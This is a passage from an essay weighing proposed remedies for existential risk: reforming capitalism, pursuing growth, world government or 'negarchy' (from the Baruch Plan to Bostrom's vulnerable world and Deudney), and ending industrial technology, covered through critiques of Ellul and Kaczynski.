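*Ethics of the Far Future*, a 2021 reply to an earlier draft of his paper, accepts much of the diagnosis but proposes a remedy within capitalism. A corporation can legally exist forever, and shareholders who leave can sell their shares but cannot withdraw the company's assets. It could therefore act as an "immortal investor" and plan for centuries. Shareholders would not have to wait that long for their money, because they could sell to younger people at a price that reflected later profits.

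The reply also relies on universal investors, large institutions such as pension funds that own a small part of almost everything. If one company in a fund's portfolio pollutes a river, another may have to pay for cleaner water, and the fund bears part of that cost. A collapse of civilisation would wipe out the entire portfolio. Such funds therefore have a reason to press companies to take fewer risks, and they may accept lower returns in exchange for long-term safety.

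This is a better answer to discounting than to the public-good problem. A fund that owns 1 per cent of the world's shares would get about one cent of benefit for each dollar of damage to share values that it prevented, so it would have to organise many other funds before an expensive safeguard was worth paying for. Even all the funds together would count only lost profits, but most of what extinction would destroy has never belonged to shareholders. The article concedes in a note that future people's interests would remain an externality, and offers patient investment as a possible remedy.

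Immortal companies would still need money from mortal investors. If those investors demand quick returns, the companies have to provide them or go without the money. The proposal shows that there are alternatives to anticapitalism worth trying, but it would probably also need public regulation, which owners might resist.

### Growth as a defence of capitalism

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who care about the distant future should favour capitalism because it produces growth, and growth compounds. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year will be about 1.6 times as rich after a century as one that starts at the same size and grows at 1.5 per cent, and nearly twelve times as rich after five centuries. Gains on that scale might outweigh all the harm that markets cause.

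Venkatesh has four answers. First, he doubts that capitalism deserves all the credit for modern growth, since new science, fossil fuels and colonisation came at around the same time, though he admits that the contrast between North and South Korea is some evidence in capitalism's favour. Second, even if capitalism was best for growth in the past, he argues that some other system might be better now. Third, he argues that growth must stop compounding eventually. He cites a calculation by the philosopher William MacAskill that after 10,000 years of 2 per cent growth, the world would be producing 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fourth, he argues that growth may not make life better, since it has also brought factory farming, climate change and weapons of mass destruction.

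The limit on compounding matters little here, because it may be thousands of years away and the worst dangers may come much sooner. The possibility that growth itself raises existential risk is much more serious. Economists who have modeled the question disagree about whether growth raises or lowers that risk.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI technology that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it as long as a year of life is worth less to them than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to Americans today. That value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while their lives matter just as much.

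The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same wellbeing, people should keep using the technology for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but with a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, where the value of extra consumption falls faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 57 per cent gain and a 4 per cent risk. If each year of use carried a 2 per cent risk, they should not start. Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. He also finds that people could reasonably accept much more risk if the technology lengthened their lives.

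This counts against maximising growth regardless of the consequences, especially in countries that are already rich. But *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that slowing down can also be dangerous. Nuclear weapons would still exist in an economy that had stopped growing. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and over a long enough period catastrophe becomes practically certain. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, and growth may pay for that reduction.

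In their illustrative example, the yearly risk *h* is

*h* = *k* × *A* × *x*²

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually consume, and *k* is a constant. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption where it was and spend the gain on safety, *x* halves and the risk falls by half.

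Poor societies consume nearly everything, so risk rises at first. Richer ones gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a government that weighs consumption against safety sensibly will give up more consumption for safety, and risk eventually falls. In the example, risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance. The government does not need to be especially patient, because growth raises its willingness to give up consumption for safety much as a lower discount rate would.

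Cowen's defenders should be careful with this result, because it assumes that governments respond well to danger, and Venkatesh predicts that capitalists will prevent such a response. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances. In that case, acceleration turns a chance of lasting survival into certain catastrophe. They also say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a similar caveat that a lack of coordination could keep people from spending enough on safety.

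There is some evidence that richer societies choose more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health. But people buy health care largely for themselves and their families, so this is weak evidence that they will pay for a public good that mainly benefits strangers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, growth can be too fast if experiments become disproportionately dangerous when people do more of them at once, though the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk.

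None of these models compares capitalism with another system. They count against replacing it with a stagnant economy, but a non-capitalist economy that grew steadily and was well regulated would do fine in them. If owners do block regulation, such an economy might do better than capitalism.

### Whether the dangers would outlast capitalism

Many of the dangers are older than capitalism or have other causes. Plagues and wars killed people long before there were companies. A government project built the first atomic bomb, and the communist Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Venkatesh could still be right, because a system can be at fault for failing to deal with a danger it did not create. But he then has to show that a replacement would deal with the danger better.

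Rivalry between states makes that harder. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early growth model, one commenter objects that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a country becomes. That fear does not depend on whether a country is capitalist. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their shared border in 1969, when both countries were communist and had nuclear weapons. Countries also face a version of Alphabet's problem, since a country that provides a global safeguard pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

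The Soviet Union's record is the best-known test of whether public ownership makes an economy safer. From about 1960, its planners diverted the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake, to irrigate cotton. They expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth it. By the end of the Soviet Union, the sea had lost about half its area, its fishing industry had collapsed, and winds were blowing salt and farm chemicals off the dry bed. The planners were following cotton targets rather than market prices, and the people who lived by the sea had little power to object. The sea kept shrinking after 1991 because the new governments also wanted the cotton.

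A reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test in 1986. In some conditions, inserting its control rods could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. Specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators. Officials took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town, and they announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The plant had no private owner to protect, but ministries with targets and reputations hid bad news much as a company might.

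Neither disaster came close to ending humanity. The Soviet biological weapons programme is more relevant to existential risk. The government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The state already owned the country's biotechnology, and public ownership did not prevent the expansion or the leak.

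Capitalist countries also have a bad record. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by the Indian subsidiary of an American company, killed thousands. The Soviet cases show that ending private ownership is not enough to ensure that an economy is run carefully, but concluding that planning is worse overall would require a comparison that accounted for differences in wealth and industry.

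Venkatesh can accept this, because he wants democratic control and distrusts anyone who claims to act for society without it. Norway shows some of what democratic control can achieve. The state owns about two-thirds of the country's main oil company, and elected governments have put much of the oil money into a fund for future generations. They also keep selling oil and gas that will harm people in other countries and later centuries. So Norwegian voters have saved for their own descendants but have been much less willing to give up income for everyone else's. Norway is still mostly capitalist, though, and no country has run a democratic, mostly non-capitalist economy long enough to show whether its voters would choose differently.

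## The case for ending the independence of states

Ending capitalism would still leave a world of armed states, each with reason to build any weapon a rival might build first. Some writers think the independence of these states is the main danger. A government can disarm its citizens and make them settle their quarrels in court, but nobody can do the same to governments, so any of them may go to war over something it considers vital. After the atomic bombings of August 1945, some scientists concluded that leaving states independent had become too dangerous to continue.

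That November, Albert Einstein told the *Atlantic Monthly* that the United States should found a world government with Britain and the Soviet Union and give it the secret of the bomb. This government would control all military matters, and its only other power would be to intervene where a minority was oppressing a majority. Einstein guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but he did not expect it to end civilisation and thought the survivors could rebuild. By today's definitions, such a war would not be an existential catastrophe. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

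### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American government proposed a narrower plan. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. Under it, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest, such as research reactors. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise an illegal project.

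States would have lost several powers. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, the Authority would have controlled all uranium mining and all plants that process, convert or enrich it. Every country would have had to admit the Authority's inspectors. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto over punishment for atomic violations. Otherwise, Baruch wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing economies and governments.

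He preferred ownership to inspection alone because it makes violations easier to identify. Inspectors have to work out what each plant is really for if countries may enrich uranium for power stations. If only the Authority may enrich it, any national enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its purpose.

Baruch accepted that countries could still cheat. The Authority's plants would be spread around the world, and he estimated that a country that seized one could build a bomb within 12 months. Punishment therefore had to come quickly, so he insisted that no great power should be able to block it.

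The plan failed partly because of the order of its steps. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory before then. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported the Soviet counter-proposal, an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This agreement would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

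The historian Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, adds that the Soviet government already had an atomic project and knew that the Americans knew about it. Accepting the Baruch Plan would have exposed it to punishment it could not veto. Stalin also expected Westerners to run the new institutions. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely, though he may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of 1946 and tested its own bomb less than three years later.

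American leaders were not much more willing to take risks. After they discovered Soviet atomic spying, they feared giving up the bomb only to find that Stalin had secretly built one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be good enough.

Craig concludes that neither side would have disarmed permanently under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. This seems only half right. Stalin distrusted a limited agency because he expected the West to control it, and he would have had even more to fear from a government with an army. Craig himself accepts that states will reject a world government if one of them dominates it. The episode is good evidence that rivals will not readily give up a decisive weapon, even when only one of them has it. It does not show whether the Authority would have kept the peace if both sides had agreed to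 it.

### Whether armed states must eventually fight

The argument for world government depends heavily on how risk adds up over time. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for a system with no authority above the states, in which major war is always possible. Craig argues that if states keep nuclear weapons and the system stays anarchic, a nuclear war will come eventually. Even a small yearly risk adds up if it stays constant. In a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, quoted in the online entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly said it was "not enough to make war rare", because one great war with atomic weapons would ruin the world's cities.

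Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war vary widely. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the risk from the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe the risk has always been very low. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons keep the peace because no government will start a war that is sure to destroy its own country. If he was right, a world government would replace an arrangement that already keeps the peace.

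The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not prove that the risk is low. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom extends the argument from nuclear weapons to technologies not yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

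This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have widely varying motives. Many mainly want things like money or power, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

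He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold this low because he thinks such a disaster would be enough to justify drastic measures. So a person could accept the hypothesis and still doubt that a world of independent states leads to existential catastrophe.

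Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb that a student could make from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
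| 2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight harm | A climate so sensitive that emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that people miss even when they cooperate | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution and research beforehand |

World government would do least about hidden dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Scientists working for a world government could make the same kind of mistake.

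For the other types, Bostrom considers whether people could avoid disaster without stronger policing or governance. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe anyway. If people kept a dangerous discovery secret, other scientists would probably make it again. Restricting materials works for enriched uranium but would not work for glass and batteries.

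Changing people's motives would also achieve little against easily made weapons. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, the world has about 8,000 such people. Halving that number might hardly matter, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. If a million people were willing, halving their number would lower the chance that there are enough of them by only about 5 per cent.

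The remaining option is preventive policing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for signs that the wearer is preparing an attack, and officers review the suspicious cases. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He gave the tag the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how governments could misuse it.

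Policing does not help when the danger comes from governments, and it may even help them fight wars. In the case of the safe first strike, each state might prefer that nobody attacked but still attack out of fear that the other would. An authority above both could order them to dismantle their weapons and check that they had done so. Some dangers would require both policing and an authority above states. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would put everyone at risk.

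Bostrom also doubts that governments could safely wait until a danger was obvious. A surveillance system would take years to build, but within days of a new laboratory result's publication, a blogger might explain how to misuse it. Governments knew about the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges, though, that they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

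### Ending a condition by adding a structure

The semi-anarchic condition that Bostrom describes is mainly a lack of institutions, so people can end it only by building some. Bostrom therefore has to say exactly what should follow, whereas an anticapitalist can leave that open and say only what should end. This makes the safety of the new institutions the main issue from the start.

Under the hypothesis, the new authority would only need to prevent devastating wars, arms races and similar failures. It would not have to be a full world state, and states could keep their power over everything else. Bostrom adds that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would in theory be enough. That would end the independence of every other state, and few of their governments would consider it an improvement.

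His remedy also depends on the hypothesis being true, which he regards as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, people have one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not claim that this reason outweighs those against, which he discusses only briefly. He suggests that people might begin with limited steps, such as background checks in laboratories. A defender of targeted reform could support all of these steps.

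### The danger of a lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks ending the independence of states could be worse than the dangers it is meant to avert. In a summary of his argument for Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that other regimes lost wars. A totalitarian world government would still face succession problems, but it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer country for its subjects to compare it with.

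In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years, according to a passage he posted on Econlib. He warned that setting up a world government to deal with other catastrophes could help bring this one about.

This figure can be compared with Ord's estimates. If his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war held for each of the next ten centuries, the total risk would be about 1 per cent. A world government that removed this risk but raised the chance of lasting tyranny from 5 per cent to 7 per cent would increase the overall danger. At his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, the total would be about 29 per cent, and a government that removed most of that risk could be worth the added chance of tyranny. All these numbers are guesses, and the 1 per cent leaves out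 the effect of hostility between states on defences against other hazards, which it weakens. A tyranny that ended after a thousand years might also not count as an existential catastrophe. Even so, the case for a world authority, first inspired by nuclear weapons, may now depend more on the risk of engineered pandemics.

Others share Caplan's worry without expecting tyranny. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not escape bad policies by moving to another country. One guess, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that a world government would have far less than a 50 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two, but that the outcome would be bad enough to take the risk seriously.

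Defenders of global governance reply that the status quo is dangerous too. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained that people who study catastrophes dwell on the risks of government and forget the risks of anarchy. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a totalitarian regime would have to take several unlikely steps to last, beginning with dominance over much of the world. This is less reassuring about a world government, because a tyrant who captured it would already have that dominance.

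Bostrom responds by proposing a system that nobody could use alone. Several independent bodies would have to consent before a surveillance network could operate, and each would see only the information it needed. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent frightened governments from building a cruder one in a crisis. These ideas could lower the risk, but Caplan's point about foreign rivals still applies, because an authority strong enough to disarm a great power against its will would be hard for anyone else to restrain.

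### Who would speak for humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed that security policy should protect humankind as a whole, because policies meant to protect one nation can worsen the threats to everyone. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond that this changes more than what governments protect. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something's survival is at stake. In a national emergency, people can at least hold a particular government responsible, but it is much less clear who authorised someone who claims to act for humanity.

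Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is close and has a fairly direct cause, such as an army at the border, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. Risks can be distant and uncertain, and there is always another one. If governments treat every existential risk as a threat, exceptional measures could become permanent. Hobson and Corry see Bostrom's global surveillance as the most dramatic example of this. They fear that a "global security elite" would pursue the interests of the states that are already powerful and call them the interests of humanity.

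They do not show that the dangers are exaggerated or offer another way to prevent them. But their argument makes Caplan's worry more plausible, since a tyrant would not have to seize power openly if people had already accepted an endless emergency. It also resembles Stalin's objection to the Baruch Plan, which he thought would disguise American control as international control.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is more sympathetic to Sears's idea. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear war is an objective threat to humanity's existence and already amounts to an emergency, and that the liberal international order has failed because it has prioritized spreading liberal internationalism and maintaining the nuclear order. If so, caution about declaring an emergency also carries risks. But even if the threat is objective, someone would still have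 to decide what the emergency permits, and it would remain unclear who that should be.

### Civil war in place of war between states

A world government would also have to keep the peace among its members. Craig argues that it would need a monopoly on the weapons of war, much as the sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force. Suppose it could pass laws but Russia kept its warheads. If Russia then refused to obey an important law, the world government would have to either back down and lose its authority or fight a civil war against a member that still had nuclear weapons.

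A monopoly would not remove this danger completely, because an army or a government can split. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons in case a country secretly rebuilt its own. A struggle over the world's only arsenal could be at least as frightening as the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, when, as Bostrom mentions, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

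The best reply is that a world authority could abolish the weapons, so a civil war would at least begin without them. But people would still know how to make them, and the sides in a long war could race to rebuild them.

### Mutual restraint without a single ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy between states too dangerous. But he also rejects a world state, because governments have killed people on a huge scale, and nobody could escape a murderous one that ruled the whole world. He proposes "negarchy", a system in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules over them all.

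Ordinary states concentrate power partly because they have foreign enemies. A world government would have none, so Deudney thinks its designers could leave out the large central army that makes a state dangerous to its own people. States would bind one another through agreements that gained authority over time, while they reduced their arsenals and made the remaining weapons slower to use. For example, a global agency could hold part of each country's launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. No president could then start a nuclear war alone in a few minutes, and the agency could not start one either.

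In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney also explained why he does not expect a world state to form through conquest, which is how states usually grew. Nuclear weapons make it easier to destroy an enemy but much harder to conquer one, so they make it more urgent to escape anarchy while blocking the usual way of doing so. The members of the European Union have pooled some of their powers without conquest, though they were friendly countries.

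Deudney's main historical example, described in *The Philadelphian system*, is the early United States. From 1787 to 1861, the American states belonged to a union that was neither an anarchy nor a centralised state. It ended in a civil war that killed over 600,000 people. The example shows that mutual restraint can work for generations but may give way when members disagree about something as fundamental as slavery. Among states with nuclear weapons, one such failure could cause an existential catastrophe.

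Craig has two objections to Deudney. First, a system without a central monopoly could not guarantee that every state had disarmed, so states that wanted certainty in 1946 would want it again. Second, the new institutions would in practice reflect American power and liberal values, a "Pax Americana" that illiberal nuclear states would refuse to join. He adds that no powerful supranational body for arms control appeared during or after the Cold War.

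The first objection is stronger against complete disarmament than against Deudney's smaller steps. A government that shared its launch codes would keep its warheads, so it would not need to be certain that its rivals had given up theirs. But it could probably replace the codes if relations broke down, which would remove the restraint when it was most needed. The second objection is harder to answer, because Russia and China would have to trust the people who ran the agency.

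Deudney is pessimistic about how soon any of this could happen. Like many others, he once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to shock governments into reforming the system. By 2016 he thought it might instead set off a long period of arms racing and further nuclear attacks.

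## The case for ending industrial technology

Some writers conclude that industrial technology is the structure to remove, because it makes private ownership and independent states so dangerous. Armies with swords can kill millions of people, but they cannot end humanity, and neither can companies that make only harmless goods such as cloth.

The low risk from natural hazards gives this view some appeal. Humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting another 100,000 years if natural hazards carry a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction per century and nothing else threatens it. If the total risk of existential catastrophe stays at one in six per century, the chance of avoiding one for just 1,000 years is about 16 per cent.

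This comparison assumes that people could end industry, survive doing so and keep it from returning. They would not need to end industry if they could give up only the dangerous technologies, and much of the argument is about whether they can.

### Ellul's technological system

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the best-known account of technology as a single system. His book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. It is about "technique", his term for any method worked out rationally to get the most efficient result. Technique includes machines, but also assembly lines and advertising campaigns.

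Ellul argued that techniques depend on one another, so changing one affects many others. A hospital that buys a scanner also needs reliable electricity, trained technicians, spare parts and a records system, and each of these needs further techniques. He also thought the system had come to grow largely by itself, because people choose the more efficient method whatever else it does to their lives.

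If Ellul was right, it does not much matter whether people use a particular technique well, because they can judge it only as part of the whole. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* describes his remedy as a general change in people's habits or values. He did not call for sabotage. A hostile review, Reason's *The Technological Society*, dismisses autonomous technique as a "fantasy" but accepts that Ellul wanted to change attitudes so that people would eventually stop making new machines.

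*Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, notes that many critics have found Ellul fatalistic. The complaint seems fair, because if particular choices no longer matter, it is hard to see how a general change of values could begin.

Societies can also sometimes restrict a harmful use of technology while keeping a useful one, even when both depend on the same industry. Waterworks use chlorine to kill bacteria, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The 1993 treaty bans chemical weapons but lets countries make chlorine for water. The ban has not always worked, since Syria's air force dropped chlorine on towns after Syria had joined the treaty, but most countries have clean water and do not use poison gas.

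### Kaczynski's claim that technology is indivisible

Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who had read Ellul, argued for ending industry. He murdered three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995, and nothing in his arguments excuses the killings. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen examines these arguments in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) because they were already widely known and philosophers had hardly criticised them.

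In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) quotes a passage in which Kaczynski calls modern technology "a unified system" and concludes that people cannot keep the good parts and get rid of the bad. Kaczynski gives the example of medicine, which depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich and technically advanced society can make.

The point about medicine is correct, and Kurzweil agrees that technology's benefits and risks are deeply entangled. But the conclusion does not follow. A country with the nuclear physics needed to build a bomb can still choose not to build one. Japan, for example, has reactors and plutonium separated from used fuel, but no nuclear weapons.

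Japan could build them if it chose to, though, which suggests a weaker conclusion that is harder to dismiss, that people cannot keep modern science without keeping the ability to do great harm. That may be tolerable when using the ability takes a government, a large budget and several years, because others have time to notice and object. It is much less tolerable if a single biology graduate could cause such harm in a few weeks.

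Kaczynski also argues that people never get a good moment to refuse a new technology. Cars were useful to the first people who bought them. Cities then grew in ways that made walking difficult, so people who would have preferred to walk needed cars too. He expects the same of genetic engineering. Few people would oppose a technique that prevents a hereditary disease, but after many such improvements, people would be manufactured products.

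This describes well how a series of sensible choices can lead to a result nobody chose, but it does not show that the result is irreversible. Many city governments have closed streets to cars and built cycle lanes without giving up ambulances or lorries.

### Kaczynski's claim that competition ends in collapse

Kaczynski's second argument, from a book he published in 2016, is more directly about extinction. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, quotes it at length. It goes roughly as follows:

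1. Wherever there are enough resources, groups arise that preserve and extend themselves. Companies and states are examples.
2. Groups that pursue short-term power defeat those that hold back for the sake of the distant future.
3. Modern transport and communication let the winners operate worldwide, so a few global groups end up with most of the power.
4. These groups depend on conditions that must stay within certain limits. None of them prepares for a breakdown, because its rivals would spend the same resources on growing.
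5. The world is now so complex and closely connected that a breakdown in one place can spread everywhere. Competition will eventually cause one that humans and other complex life cannot survive.

Kaczynski thinks this also explains why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In his view, they all destroyed themselves. He concludes that industrial society should collapse soon, while some people would still survive it.

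The claim about short-term power resembles Venkatesh's story about Alphabet, but it applies to competing groups of any kind. If it is true, replacing capitalism would not help, since socialist states also compete. An alliance of small communities would not help either, because an alliance with worldwide influence would be another global competitor. The argument might not apply to a world authority without rivals, unless factions inside it competed in the same way.

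Hanson rejects the claim that competitors cannot afford to prepare for rare disasters, because most large organisations spend heavily on this. He adds that researchers could easily test the theory on small systems of competitors, and he knows of no test that supports it.

He seems right about disasters that happen fairly often. Suppose a precaution uses 1 per cent of a group's resources each year and fully protects the group from a disaster that would otherwise destroy half of what it has. In the long run, the cautious group does better if the disaster comes more often than about once in 70 years. If it comes once in a thousand years, the careless group will usually have taken over long before then. Kaczynski's claim is therefore too general, because competition favours groups that prepare for floods and bank failures. But it may well hold for the rare events that matter most here, where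 preparing can put a group at a disadvantage.

Hanson also appeals to history. The world has been closely connected for centuries, and in that time its economy has never shrunk by half. A total collapse would take at least thirty halvings. Thirty halvings of today's population would leave about seven people. This history is good evidence that the world economy is not on the edge of collapse. It is weaker evidence about an engineered pandemic, because nobody could have caused one for most of that time, and it could kill people without the economy collapsing first.

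The silence of the stars doesn't help Kaczynski much, because it is also what astronomers would find if life or intelligence hardly ever arose.

Hanson adds that anyone who believed the theory should prefer to divide the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions. That would be an enormous change, but far less destructive than ending industry. Kaczynski could reply that any region that broke out of its isolation would gain power over the others. But his own plan has the same problem, because any region that returned to industry would also gain power over the others.

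### Moen's objections

Moen argues that Kaczynski draws his conclusion from his values before looking at any evidence. Kaczynski lists the harms of technology and leaves out benefits such as vaccines, sewers and a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He admits that people without technology are helpless against disease, but says they can accept the risk "stoically". Moen asks why office workers could not accept their boredom stoically too. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is nobody's fault, while society imposes the harms of technology. That difference might matter for assigning blame, but it does not show that people who die of smallpox have better lives than office workers.

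Given Kaczynski's values, people have almost nothing to lose by destroying industry, so it hardly matters whether the attempt would succeed. Moen thinks the argument depends mainly on this. But someone who cared only about preventing extinction could reject those values and still accept the theory about competition, so Moen's other objections matter more here.

Kaczynski claims that industrial society has only two possible futures. Either technology will wipe people out, or it will leave nearly all of them living like domestic animals, comfortable but not free. Moen replies that even if these are the most likely outcomes, Kaczynski gives no reason to rule out all the others, including a future in which people live longer and better than they do now. Kaczynski also insists that no society can predict its own behaviour for long, and if that is true, he cannot know that only two outcomes are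 possible.

The same uncertainty undermines his plan. He would have to predict that industry would end everywhere, that those who ended it would then give up their own technology and power, and that small communities would follow. These predictions are at least as ambitious as the forecasts that Popper thought nobody could make.

Moen's remaining objection uses Kaczynski's own view of competition against him. If some countries gave up industry and one did not, that country would soon be far stronger than the rest, so the shutdown would have to happen in every country at once. It would also have to last, which means someone would have to find and close any new factory in the world. That would be very hard without radios or aircraft.

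A sudden end to industry would kill most people alive. The world had about a billion people in 1800 and now has more than eight billion, many of whom eat food grown with factory-made fertiliser. A slow retreat over many generations might avoid a famine, but every country would have to forgo the advantages of industry for centuries, and the dangerous technologies would stay in use for much of that time.

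Moen does take two of Kaczynski's worries seriously. The first is that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will lead to. The inventors of the printing press could not have known that it would help start the Reformation. The second is that even if people could foresee a danger, they might be unable to avoid it, because a group that refuses a useful technology loses ground to one that accepts it.

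Moen notes that supporters of technology, such as Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, share these worries. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that human psychology evolved for small tribes with simple weapons and cannot safely handle modern ones. Bostrom and Savulescu want stronger institutions and more international cooperation, and Savulescu would also use drugs or other means to make people less aggressive and less short-sighted. Moen finds such proposals much more promising than Kaczynski's, but admits that it is hard to say whether they would work.

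### Joy's call to give up fields of research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared these worries but did not want to end industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes being troubled by a passage about machines taking over human decisions, then discovering that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's victims was a friend of Joy's. Joy called the attacks murderous but felt he had to answer the reasoning.

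Joy was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an escaped microbe or tiny robot could multiply into billions. He also expected that people could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require.

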